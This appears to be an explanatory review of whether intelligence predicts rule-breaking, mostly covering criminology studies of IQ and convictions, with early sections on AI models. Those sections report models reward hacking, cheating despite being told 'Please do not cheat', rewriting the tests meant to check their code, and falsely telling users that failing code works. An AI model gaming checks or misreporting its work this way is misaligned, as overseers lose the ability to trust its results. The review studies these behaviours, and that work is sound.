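# Is Greater Intelligence Linked to More or Less Rule-Breaking? Evidence from People and AI Models

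## What to count as intelligence and as rule-breaking

Studies of people usually find that the more intelligent break rules less often. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, note that earlier research consistently tied lower cognitive ability to a higher risk of violent and other antisocial behaviour, though researchers still dispute the cause. Findings on AI models conflict. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists some tests in which more capable models mostly cheat more and one in which they cheat less.

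The answer depends largely on how researchers define intelligence and rule-breaking. "Rule-breaking" here covers crime, cheating and lying by people, and reward hacking and deception by AI models. "Intelligence" needs separate definitions for people and machines.

### Intelligence in people

Psychologists measure intelligence with tests that ask people to do things like define words, repeat digits backwards or copy a pattern with blocks. In 1904 Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, however different the tests look. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found the same pattern in all of them, as Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) recount in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. General cognitive ability, or *g*, is what the tests have in common, and it accounts for about 40% of the differences between people's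 scores. The rest comes from narrower talents such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and measurement error.

Nobody knows what produces *g*. It may be a single capacity or a by-product of many overlapping ones. A study of crime doesn't need to settle that, because the ranking is stable. People rank in much the same order on two different sets of tests, and scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. Deary and colleagues also warn that intelligence tests miss a great deal about how people differ.

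IQ is one scale for general cognitive ability. Its average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. On a bell-shaped curve, about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average, which for IQ is between 85 and 115. The Swedish army scored its conscripts on a coarser scale, the stanine, which runs from 1 to 9 with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The lowest 4% of people get a 1, the middle 20% get a 5 and the top 4% get a 9. One stanine is half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, so a stanine of 3 corresponds to an IQ in the 80s.

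### Capability in AI models

Most of the AI models in this research are large language models, programs that first learn to predict text and then go through post-training, which shapes how they behave. A model's capability is how well it performs on tasks. Researchers usually summarise it with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science.

Models' benchmark scores are correlated, much as human test scores are. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences between models across 12 tests. The figure was 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). These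 figures are well above the 40% found in people, but they are inflated. As Krakauer points out, models are not independent draws from a population. Companies build each one to improve on the last, so early models score low on every test and later ones score high, and that alone pushes the correlations up. Companies also tune their models to well-known benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it likens to an IQ test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

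expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If D is 145.4 and α is 0.21, a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

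Such an index is better at ranking than at measuring how far apart two scores are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the gaps between scores depend on the curve the statistician assumes, and that IQ has the same weakness, since the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index can still support a claim that cheating rises with capability, but its support for a claim about how steeply cheating rises is weaker.

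Size and release date are also often used as stand-ins for capability. Size is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in a model. Size and the computation used in training together make up a model's scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* shows that models of very different sizes and release dates can reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Phi-3-mini had passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. Size is still related to capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a factor study that found a correlation of 0.70 between a comprehension factor and the logarithm of model size. But size is a poor guide to capability across years in which training methods changed.

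Post-training widens the gap. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's essay showing that the OpenAI models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

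Release date is the loosest of the three measures. Newer models tend to score higher on Krakauer's general factor, but they have usually also had more reinforcement learning and can use more tools. If newer models cheat more, capability is only one possible cause.

### Kinds of rule-breaking

Studies of people and of AI models measure six main things:

- Convictions: a court finds a man guilty of assault, and the verdict enters a national register.
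- Self-reported offences: a teenager admits to shoplifting in an anonymous questionnaire.
- Cheating: a student copies a neighbour's answers in an exam.
- Lying: an employee phones in sick from the beach.
- Reward hacking: a program playing a boat-racing game circles to collect power-ups and never completes the race.
- Deception: a coding assistant tells its user that a program works after watching it fail.

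An offence leads to a conviction only if someone reports it, the police find the offender and a court convicts. Frisell and colleagues add that the Swedish register excludes crimes by children under 15, the age of criminal responsibility. Self-reports can include offences that never reached court, but they depend on people remembering and admitting what they did.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure in a way its designer did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally, using r\* for what the designer wants from an output and r̃ for the score used in training. The difference, r\* − r̃, is the "proxy gap". Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*. In the boat race, r̃ is points and r\* is finishing the course. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, the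 observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The definition is broad. Wang and colleagues include padded answers and flattery that please a human rater, as well as rewriting the tests meant to check a model's code. It also doesn't require intent. Rogero describes an image model that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. Nobody would call that cheating, so studies of cheating use a narrower measure, the cheating rate, which is the share of attempts in which a model breaks the rules of the task as the particular test defines them.

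Deception is causing someone to believe something false by saying or doing what one has reason to think is misleading. The plainest form is lying, which is asserting what one believes to be false, but a speaker can also deceive with a true statement chosen to mislead. An honest mistake is not deception, and AI models often state falsehoods by mistake. To call a model's false statement deceptive, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the model had reason to think it was misleading, such as a failed test in the model's own record of the session.

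### Immoral, illegal and against instructions

These acts break different sorts of rules. Lying to a friend is usually wrong but legal. Copying in an exam breaks the school's rules but, in most places, no law. In Sweden, failing to turn up for conscription was a punishable offence for decades, so a pacifist who stayed away on principle broke the law for a moral reason. A link between intelligence and convictions is therefore weak evidence about how intelligence relates to goodness.

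For AI models the rule is usually an instruction, and a developer can change it with a sentence. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model reward hacked in 80% of attempts on a task. When METR added the words "Please do not cheat", the model still reward hacked in 80% of attempts, but it was now also disobeying an instruction. Some developers instead tell the model during training that reward hacking is fine, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model may then exploit the same flaw without disobeying anyone, although the exploit is still not what the task's designer wanted. Obeying an instruction can also be immoral, as when a user asks for a convincing fake invoice and the model supplies one.

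### Reading a correlation, a difference and a rate

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation between two quantities. If IQ and offending are negatively correlated, people with higher IQ scores offend less on average, with more exceptions the closer the correlation is to 0.

A standardised difference, or Cohen's *d*, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. Among the full brothers in the Swedish conscript data, men without a violent conviction averaged 5.2 stanines and men with one averaged 3.9. The standard deviations were 1.9 and 1.7, so dividing the 1.3-stanine gap by roughly 1.8 gives a *d* of 0.72. The gap is about 10 points on the IQ scale. The groups still overlap a good deal. If both follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man without a violent conviction would outscore a randomly chosen man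 with one about 70% of the time.

In the same group, 6.6% of men had a violent conviction. Because so few did, the difference of *d* = 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.17. If half the men had been offenders, the same *d* would have meant a correlation of about −0.34. One paper can therefore report a "large" difference and another a "small" correlation from the same data.

Changes in rates need similar care. Deary and colleagues report that people who score 15 IQ points higher in youth have a 20–25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. The correlation with mortality is typically just 0.15 to 0.2. If 10 in 100 people with average scores died over some period, a 20–25% lower risk would mean 7.5 to 8 deaths per 100 people scoring 15 points higher.

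Cheating rates for AI models are calculated from different totals. In an audit that Rogero cites, the software company Cursor judged that one model had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its *successful* solutions to a set of programming tasks. This figure excludes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable to a cheating rate calculated from all attempts.

### Ability, propensity, opportunity and need

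An agent may keep the rules for four different reasons. It may lack the ability to break them, as when a model cannot find the hidden answer file to copy from. It may lack the propensity, meaning it is not inclined to cheat even when it could. It may have no opportunity, like a clerk who never handles cash. Or it may have no need, like a student who already knows the answers.

Greater intelligence can plausibly both encourage and discourage rule-breaking. It makes a fraud easier to devise, and it can lead to jobs with more to steal. It also makes honest success more likely, which removes a common motive for breaking rules. Its effect on propensity could go either way. There is no reason to expect the net effect to be in the same direction in every setting.

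An overall cheating rate can hide large differences in how models behave when they cannot solve a task honestly. Suppose a strong model solves 90 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 5 of the other 10, while a weaker model solves 40 and cheats on 6 of the other 60. Their overall cheating rates are 5% and 6%, so the strong model looks slightly better behaved. But on the tasks they cannot solve honestly, the strong model cheats half the time and the weaker one a tenth of the time. The weaker model may still be no less willing to cheat, since it may have missed the loopholes. To separate these explanations, a tester has to vary one thing at a time, for instance by making the tasks harder (need) or blocking a known exploit (opportunity).

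Even a strong link across individuals does not by itself show that intelligence changes behaviour. A confounder, a factor that affects both, could produce the link. For example, a chaotic home might lower a child's test scores and also raise the chance of a conviction. Behaviour could also affect test scores. Frisell and colleagues mention that badly behaved children may skip school, or pay little attention during the test, and score lower as a result. AI models that differ in capability usually also differ in maker, release date and post-training, any of which might explain a difference in how often they cheat.

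## Estimating the link between intelligence and crime

Researchers need to know how large the link between intelligence and crime is before they can ask what causes it. To measure it, they need a test with a fixed scale and a comparison group from the general population, both of which the earliest studies lacked.

### Early claims about "feeble-minded" criminals

Henry Goddard ran the research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for children then called feeble-minded. In *Feeble-Mindedness*, Goddard (1914) listed 16 groups of offenders, mostly reformatory inmates, in which between 28% and 89% were rated mentally defective. He concluded that at least half of all criminals were mentally defective.

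Many of the examiners used Alfred Binet's intelligence test, which expresses a score as a "mental age". Goddard defined feeble-mindedness to include anyone with a mental age of up to 12, but nobody knew how many ordinary adults would score that low. The psychologist J. E. Wallace Wallin complained at the time, in *Who Is Feeble-Minded?*, that examiners had used inaccurate standards to label thousands of people feeble-minded for scoring at the level of a child of ten to twelve. Goddard had also remarked that more expert examiners found more feeble-minded offenders, which gave other examiners a reason to find more.

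The sociologist Edwin Sutherland's *Mental Deficiency and Crime* (1931) reviewed about 350 American studies covering some 175,000 offenders. The typical study from 1910–14 classed 51% of offenders as feeble-minded, while the typical study from 1925–28 classed only 20% that way. Examiners had changed their standards over that period, and criminals had probably not become more intelligent. At one workhouse in Columbus, the share of inmates classed as feeble-minded ranged from 19% to 50%, depending on which of twelve standards the examiner used. On the test that the US Army had given its recruits, prisoners scored about the same as recruits of the same background from the same state.

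According to *Crime and Intelligence*, a chapter of an Open Oregon criminology textbook, Goddard later admitted that his work was deeply flawed, but it had already influenced policy. Sutherland concluded that low intelligence was a relatively unimportant cause of crime, and most criminologists accepted this until the 1970s. He conceded that the army's recruits might not represent the general population, and larger studies with better comparison groups have since found a clear link, which suggests that he understated it.

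### The Swedish conscripts

The largest of these studies is by Frisell and colleagues. Sweden gave nearly all its young men the same intelligence test at conscription, usually at 18, and rescaled the scores every year to keep the average at 5 on the nine-point stanine scale. Of the 874,388 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, the researchers kept the 700,514 who took the test between 1980 and 1993 and had complete records. They looked up each man's convictions from 1973 to 2009, when the youngest men were 34 and the oldest 48.

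"Violent crime" here includes homicide, assault, robbery, arson and unlawful threats, but not sexual offences. The register lists convictions even when the sentence was a fine or psychiatric care. Swedish law also rules out plea bargains, so a violent offender cannot negotiate a lesser charge.

Men with higher scores were less likely to have a violent conviction. The coefficient was −0.19 per stanine point (95% confidence interval −0.19 to −0.18). The detailed results come from a subset of the cohort consisting of 238,390 full brothers, one pair from each family. Among these brothers, the gap between convicted and unconvicted men was about seven tenths of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.72), although Frisell and colleagues end their paper by describing it as "more than a standard deviation".

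Average scores differed little by type of violent crime. Among full and half-brothers combined, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 points, compared with 3.8 for men convicted of assault, 3.6 for robbery, 3.6 for homicide and 3.4 for threats. These averages correspond to an IQ of about 101 for men with no violent conviction and about 90 for men convicted of homicide.

The study excludes women, immigrants, and men whom the army excused because of illness or intellectual disability. Some of the convictions also came before the test, which is a minor flaw. The coefficient is a raw association, so it includes any effect of family background, which Frisell and colleagues went on to examine by comparing brothers. It also reflects only the offenders whom the police caught.

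### From the coefficient to conviction rates

A coefficient of −0.19 does not mean that each extra point lowers the conviction rate by 19%, or by 0.19 percentage points. It comes from a probit model, which treats a conviction as the crossing of a threshold. Suppose that every man has some underlying tendency towards a violent conviction, that these tendencies follow a bell curve, and that only men above a certain point on the curve end up with a conviction. Each extra stanine point then lowers a man's expected tendency by 0.19 standard deviations. As a formula:

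probability of a violent conviction = Φ(c − 0.19x)

Here x is the number of points by which a man scores above the average, c sets the rate for a man of average score, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The overall conviction rate among the full brothers is enough to work out c:

1. The overall rate is 6.6%, and 6.6% of a standard bell curve lies below −1.506.
2. That rate covers men of all scores, and the differences in their scores add some spread to their tendencies. The standard deviation of the scores is about 1.9 points, so the added spread is 0.19 × 1.9 = 0.36. The total spread is √(1 + 0.36²) = 1.063, which makes c equal to −1.506 × 1.063 = −1.60.
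3. For a man of average score, the probability is Φ(−1.60), or 5.5%. For a man two points lower it is Φ(−1.60 + 0.38) = Φ(−1.22), or 11.1%. For a man two points higher it is Φ(−1.60 − 0.38) = Φ(−1.98), or 2.4%.

Two stanine points are 15 IQ points. Repeating the calculation at four points above and below the average gives this table:

| Score relative to average | In IQ points | Implied rate of violent conviction |
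|---|---|---|
| 4 points below | −30 | 20% |
| 2 points below | −15 | 11% |
| Average | 0 | 5.5% |
| 2 points above | +15 | 2.4% |
| 4 points above | +30 | 0.9% |

Men with average scores have a lower rate (5.5%) than the whole group (6.6%) because the rate rises more steeply below the average score than it falls above it.

In the table, men who score 15 IQ points below the average are between four and five times as likely to have a violent conviction as men who score 15 points above it. Even so, 89% of the men at the lower score have no violent conviction.

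The ratio also depends on how common convictions are. In the study, 14.1% of half-brothers had a violent conviction, about twice the rate among full brothers, but their coefficient was nearly the same, at −0.18. The same calculation gives a conviction rate of about 22% for half-brothers two points below the average and 7% for those two points above. The gap in percentage points is wider than among full brothers, but the ratio is smaller, at about three to one.

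Errors in the test make the slope look flatter than it is. When the army retested some men on an earlier version, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the time between tests. Frisell and colleagues think that between 10% and 20% of the variation in scores is probably error, which would shrink the coefficient by about the same proportion. With a perfect test, the coefficient would be between −0.21 and −0.24.

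Smaller studies in other places have found links of similar strength. In the encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime*, the sociologist Bradley Wright puts the usual correlation at about −0.20 and says offenders usually score 8 to 10 IQ points lower than others. Among 4,552 Danish men, the correlation between test scores and recorded offences was −0.19. Among 430 boys in Pittsburgh, who reported their own offences, it was −0.22. In San Diego, IQ correlated at −0.16 with serious offences such as robbery and car theft, but at only −0.08 with minor offences such as petty theft and truancy. In a Swedish study of only 122 males, IQ at age three correlated at −0.25 with the number of offences on their records by age 30.

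### The shape of the curve

Using a single coefficient means assuming that the link has the same basic form at every level of ability, which was nearly true in Sweden. The share of men with a violent conviction fell at each step up the nine-point scale. The probit model slightly overestimated the rates at both ends, so the true figures for the top and bottom rows of the table are probably a little lower than 0.9% and 20%.

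A second study, *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015), covers a wider range of crimes. It uses nine measures of offending from official records for Finnish men born in 1987. The men had taken verbal, mathematical and spatial tests during military service, and the researchers analyzed each test score separately as well as the total. The relationship between scores and offending was mostly linear, with some curvature at the very lowest and very highest scores.

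In *Dull minds and criminal acts*, the psychologist James Thompson (2015) reports that the data covered 21,513 men, scored from 1 to 9. Men scoring 1 to 3 were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those scoring 7 to 9. Thompson puts the ratio for violent crime higher, at roughly ten to one between the lowest and highest fifths. The Swedish model gives a ratio of about seven to one for violent convictions between men scoring 1 to 3 and those scoring 7 to 9. Both countries' results fit the earlier finding that low scores are more closely linked to violence than to crime in general.

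In the Finnish data, Schwartz and colleagues found that all three cognitive tests predicted offending about equally well, which suggests that general cognitive ability, rather than verbal ability in particular, accounts for most of the link. Wright reports that earlier studies consistently found offenders to be weak on verbal tests but close to normal on puzzles and other non-verbal tests. In the Pittsburgh study, whose sample was one-fiftieth the size of the Finnish one, the correlation with delinquency was −0.33 for verbal IQ and −0.06 for non-verbal IQ.

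The men with the lowest scores offended slightly less than those with the next-lowest scores. In 1931, Sutherland noticed hints of this in several investigators' reports that "dull" people offended more than people with a definite disability. Thompson suggests that carers may supervise the least able men and so leave them fewer chances to offend. These men still offend more than average. *Forensic Psychiatric Care of Intellectually Disabled Offenders Diminishes Risk for Criminal Recidivism* (Ahlgrén-Rimpiläinen, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found men with an intellectual disability were three times as likely as other men to have a previous conviction, and women four times as likely.

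Conscript data are a poor guide to the low end of the intelligence range. The Finnish test covers the vast majority of men (Ollikainen, Pekkarinen and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Secondary Education on Cognitive and Non-cognitive Skills*), but it may miss those whose disability kept them out of the army.

Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, found a much more pronounced bend in American data from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, with people at both low and high IQs offending less than those in between. Their curve is not directly comparable with the Scandinavian ones, because they tried to remove the influence of social background. They used propensity scores, which summarise how likely someone with a given background is to have a given IQ, so that researchers can compare people of different IQs but similar backgrounds. The method is unreliable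 when such people are scarce. If hardly any children from rich families score very low, there is almost nobody to compare the low scorers from poor families with. Mears and Cochran warn that the distribution of social background may prevent statistical methods from giving an unbiased answer. Their result is a reason to doubt that the line is straight everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about the raw pattern than the conscript data from two countries.

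Much less is known about offending among the highest scorers. Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* describes Finnish data in which the decline in offending levelled off or slightly reversed at the highest scores. That reversal probably reflects very few offenders. The top category on a nine-point scale normally holds about 4% of people, which would be some 860 of the Finnish men. If 1% of them had a particular kind of conviction, that would be about nine men, and four or five more would raise the rate by half. The Finnish records also stop at age 21, too early to capture most embezzlement. The Swedish study followed far more men for longer and found no upturn, but it counted only violent crime.

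Neither study can separate bright men from exceptionally bright ones, because the top category starts at an IQ of about 126, so a man at 128 and a man at 160 get the same score. The type of crime could also matter more at high IQs. In the old prison studies that Sutherland reviewed, people convicted of fraud tended to score higher than other offenders. There is good evidence that men with IQs around 115 to 125 have fewer violent convictions than men of average IQ, but it is still unclear whether the decline continues above that range or applies to financial crime.

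### Combining many studies

National registers are rare, and most research on offenders' abilities uses much smaller samples. Hutten and colleagues combined 101 studies published between January 2000 and March 2025, with 12,789 participants, or about 127 per study. Offenders did worse than non-offenders on every broad type of mental test. The average gap was *g* = 0.44, where *g* is a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples (unrelated to the *g* of general cognitive ability). The gaps were largest for understanding other people (0.56) and language (0.53), and smallest for coordinating perception and movement (0.24).

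The gap of 0.44 is well below the 0.72 among the Swedish brothers, perhaps partly because each of these tests measures one fairly narrow function, whereas the Swedish score combined four different tests. The gap also depends on the comparison group, and it largely disappeared when researchers compared offenders with non-offending patients from clinics. Hutten and colleagues infer that the low scores may reflect poor mental functioning in general, rather than anything particular to offenders.

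Results also vary widely across studies of this kind. Griffith, Nowalis and Monroe-Gulick, in *Executive Functioning and Offending Behavior*, combined 37 studies of executive functioning, the abilities used for planning and self-control. Offenders scored lower by *d* = 0.55 on average, but 84.8% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average does not describe any particular group of offenders very well. *Low intellectual ability does not predict violent crime* (2018) reports no link in a military forensic sample. Armed forces usually turn away the lowest scorers, and a forensic sample consists of people already in trouble, so a link that exists in the general population could easily disappear in such a sample.

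Other researchers have tested whether high intelligence protects children who are otherwise likely to offend, such as those whose parents neglect them or have criminal records. Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligence as a protective factor against offending*, reviewed 15 studies that followed people over time. Among high-risk children, the odds of not offending were 2.32 times as high for those with higher intelligence. Among low-risk children, they were 1.33 times as high, with a confidence interval (0.88 to 2.01) that includes no effect.

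Suppose that 40 of every 100 high-risk children with lower intelligence go on to offend. An odds ratio of 2.32 would mean that about 22 of every 100 with higher intelligence do so. If 10 of every 100 low-risk children with lower intelligence offend, an odds ratio of 1.33 would mean that about 8 of every 100 with higher intelligence do. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, although Ttofi and colleagues caution that the studies varied widely in how they defined and tested protection.

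Individual studies show the same pattern. Farrington, Ttofi and Piquero's *Risk, promotive, and protective factors in youth offending* (2016) used a long-running study of London boys and found that high intelligence, both verbal and non-verbal, offset some of the risk from poor child-rearing. Researchers at Örebro University looked for protective factors among nearly 500,000 Swedish men born between 1958 and 1992. According to AlphaGalileo's *Why some avoid crime despite troubled childhoods*, men with higher cognitive ability had a lower risk of conviction, and so did men with high blood pressure.

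### The dispute over *The Bell Curve*

In 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, a best-seller which argued that IQ strongly predicts crime and many other social problems. They wanted policymakers to shift much of their attention from poverty and unemployment to what they called cognitive disadvantage. In *Crime and the Bell Curve*, Cullen, Gendreau and colleagues (1997) reanalysed the book's data on crime and found that the effects of IQ were modest at most. They also reviewed other research on what predicts offending, and concluded that a range of other factors predict it far better than IQ does, and that many of these factors are easier to change.

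The two sides agreed that intelligence and crime are linked. Wright quotes Cullen and colleagues as saying that theories of crime must include IQ. The two sides disagreed about how strong the link is and what governments should do about it. The usual correlation of −0.20 can sound large or small depending on how one presents it.

Critics square the correlation to get the share of variation that one quantity accounts for in the other, and 0.20 squared is 4%. A task force of the American Psychological Association called this "very low", and the sociologists Scott Menard and Barbara Morse called the link "so weak as to be negligible". But squaring makes almost any single predictor of a rare event look useless. The Swedish brothers' correlation of about −0.17 accounts for only 3% of the variation, even though the table shows a more than fourfold difference in conviction rates.

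Wright prefers a conversion that makes the link look bigger. It splits people into equal halves by IQ and assumes that half of all people offend. A correlation of −0.20 then means that 60% of the low-IQ half offend and 40% of the high-IQ half, or a third fewer. These percentages are easy to picture, but they don't describe any real population, because fewer than half of people commit serious crimes.

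Comparing IQ with other predictors is a fairer way to judge the size of its link to crime. Wright cites a study of young adults in which having delinquent friends correlated with crime at 0.40 and living with one's parents at −0.32. Educational achievement predicted crime about as strongly as IQ did, while having a full-time job or a romantic partner was a weaker predictor, at −0.13. On these figures, IQ is a middling predictor. Stewart-Williams's claim that it stands "head and shoulders above" poverty, peers and personality is hard to reconcile with them, and "dwarfed" also seems too strong. The correlation for delinquent friends also overstates their influence, because people who commit crimes tend to choose friends who do the same, whereas an IQ score measured at age three cannot be a result of later crime.

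*The Bell Curve* also attributed racial differences in crime to differences in intelligence, a claim that provoked much of the anger at the book. Correlations between individuals cannot establish this claim. Groups may live in very different conditions, so whatever explains differences among people within a group need not explain the difference between group averages.

A test score's usefulness for policy depends on how well it would identify future offenders. If Sweden had flagged every conscript who scored 1, 2 or 3, the lowest 23% of men, that group would have included just under half of all men with a violent conviction, according to the probit model. That is roughly twice the group's share of the population. But about six in seven of the flagged men would have had no violent conviction by the end of the study.

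## Checking whether intelligent offenders are caught less often

If intelligent offenders are caught less often, a conviction register will show fewer of them even when people of every ability offend at the same rate. Criminologists call this the differential detection hypothesis.

If differences in detection fully explain the link between lower intelligence and crime, the link should appear in police and court records but vanish when people report their own offences. Among people who offend equally, those with a police record should also score lower on intelligence tests than those without one. Differences in detection could instead explain only part of the link. Low scorers may both offend more and be more likely to be caught for any given offence, in which case the records exaggerate a real difference.

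### Direct tests

The link between intelligence and offending also appears in self-reports. In the studies that *Intelligence and Crime* reviews, it was about as strong among the Pittsburgh boys, who reported their own offences, as among the Danish men, whose offences came from official records.

Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested the second prediction on 13-year-olds from a New Zealand birth cohort. They compared three groups. The police had caught the first group in delinquent acts. The second group had no police record but admitted to delinquency as extensive and serious as the first group's. The third had no history of delinquency. The two delinquent groups did not differ significantly in IQ, and both scored significantly lower than the third. In a companion paper, *Neuropsychological deficit and self-reported delinquency in an unselected birth cohort*, they found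 that weak verbal, spatial and memory skills explained a small part of the variation in self-reported delinquency beyond what social disadvantage explained.

These results are strong evidence against differential detection as the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. Few children have a police record at 13, and a moderate IQ gap between small groups can fail to reach statistical significance. Thirteen-year-olds also rarely commit crimes that benefit from planning.

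A study of London boys followed offenders for longer. Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe (2023), in *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents*, used data on 411 boys from a working-class area, most of them born in 1953, who took IQ tests at the age of 8 to 10. At 14 and 18, 387 of them answered questions about burglary, stealing vehicles, stealing from vehicles, shoplifting and vandalism. Of these, 246 admitted at least one offence. By the age of 26, 120 of the 246 had a conviction of some kind and 126 had none. The abler boys were more likely to have escaped conviction:

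| Childhood measure | No conviction: low scorers | Middle scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal IQ | 34.8% | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| Verbal IQ | 38.6% | 49.2% | 73.1% |
| School attainment | 27.9% | 53.6% | 67.9% |

The abler boys had also committed fewer and less serious offences, and both made a large difference to whether they were convicted. About 70% of the boys who admitted only minor offences escaped conviction, compared with 28% of those who admitted a serious one. When Farrington and colleagues allowed for the number and seriousness of offences and entered both IQ scores and school attainment together, school attainment still predicted who escaped conviction, but neither IQ score did.

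Ability may still have given these boys some protection. The attainment measure came from school tests of arithmetic, English and verbal reasoning, and a verbal reasoning test is close to an intelligence test. The researchers also used a stepwise method, which adds one predictor at a time and stops when the rest contribute nothing new. When two measures overlap as much as these do, the method tends to keep the stronger one and drop the other.

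However, the adjustment for the number of offences was coarse. It put everyone with six or more offences in one category, although the conviction rate was 57% among boys who admitted 10 to 29 offences and 88% among those who admitted 30 or more. If the more intelligent boys in that category had committed fewer offences than the rest, that partly explains why they seemed better at escaping conviction.

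American studies also find that ability helps offenders avoid arrest. Several use Add Health, a large national survey that has followed teenagers into adulthood. *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz, 2018) found that people with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for the crimes they committed. *The relationship between academic achievement and likelihood of police arrest among delinquents* (Yun, Cheong and Walsh, 2013) found that delinquents who did better at school were less likely to have ever been arrested, even after allowing for low self-control.

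*Intelligence is associated with criminal justice processing*, another Add Health paper, by Beaver, Schwartz and colleagues, found that IQ was related to contact with the justice system at stages from arrest to imprisonment, and that possible confounders did not explain the link. This does not settle whether intelligent offenders are caught less often, because low scorers would turn up more often at every stage if they either offended more or were easier to catch. Only a comparison of people with similar offending can separate these explanations.

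The London figures give a rough idea of how much detection could explain. Among boys who admitted an offence, 65% of those with low non-verbal IQ had a conviction, compared with 40% of those with high non-verbal IQ, a ratio of about 1.6. That ratio also includes the effect of the low-IQ boys committing more crimes and more serious ones. Among the Swedish conscripts, men 15 IQ points below the average were more than four times as likely to have a violent conviction as men 15 points above it. Property crime in London and violence in Sweden may not be equally easy to detect, but for detection alone to explain the Swedish gap, it would have to differ with IQ far more than it did in London.

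### How low ability could raise the risk of arrest

Most offences never lead to a conviction. The London boys admitted 4,736 offences between the ages of 10 and 18 and had 209 convictions for the same types of crime, or about 24 offences for each conviction. There were 9 offences per conviction for serious crimes and 55 for minor ones. Minkler, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Figure of Delinquency*, found more than 25 offences per police contact among 253 young Americans whom courts had sent to residential institutions. With so much crime undetected, some kinds of offender could be caught much less often than others.

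Planning is the most obvious advantage in avoiding arrest. Farrington and colleagues describe a survey of more than 11,000 prisoners in California, Michigan and Texas, including men who had offended often but seldom been arrested. These men planned more carefully and were more likely to follow a victim to a safe place before robbing them. They were also less likely to use heroin, which leaves visible signs.

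Other advantages can help suspects after the police have found them. Officers often have discretion over whether to charge a teenager, and an articulate teenager or articulate parents may talk them out of it. Poverty and race matter too. In a Seattle study that Farrington and colleagues cite, poor young people were more likely to face charges for property crime and violence than others who reported offending as often. In Pittsburgh, 62% of black boys who admitted theft or violence had a conviction, compared with 42% of white boys who did. Where poor children have lower test scores, a bias against the poor will look like a bias against people with low scores, even if the police ignore intelligence.

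### Forgetting and concealment

Self-reports also contain errors, which could bias the link in either direction. People with low scores may under-report because they forget more of their offences or misunderstand more of the questions, and the link would then look weaker than it is. People with high scores may hide more offences because they have more to lose by confessing, which would make the link look stronger. The New Zealand test has the same weakness, since it used self-reports to decide which children had offended equally.

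Farrington and colleagues checked whether boys had concealed offences by comparing their denials with their convictions. Of the 141 London boys who denied all five types of crime, eight had a conviction for one of them. Three of the eight had a reasonable excuse for the denial. One had ridden in a stolen vehicle without driving it, one had burned fencing from a pop festival as firewood, and one had cut the string on some bales of hay. The other five, 3.5% of those who denied everything, had either forgotten an offence or lied about it. But the check works only for boys with a conviction. It would miss clever boys who escaped the police, as the differential detection hypothesis predicts, and then hid their offences from the interviewer.

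The choice of questions also affects how strong the link appears. Shoplifting made up 45% of the offences that the London boys admitted. IQ is only weakly related to petty offences, so a questionnaire full of them will show a weaker link than a register of serious crime, even if everyone remembers perfectly and tells the truth.

### Offenders with very high IQs

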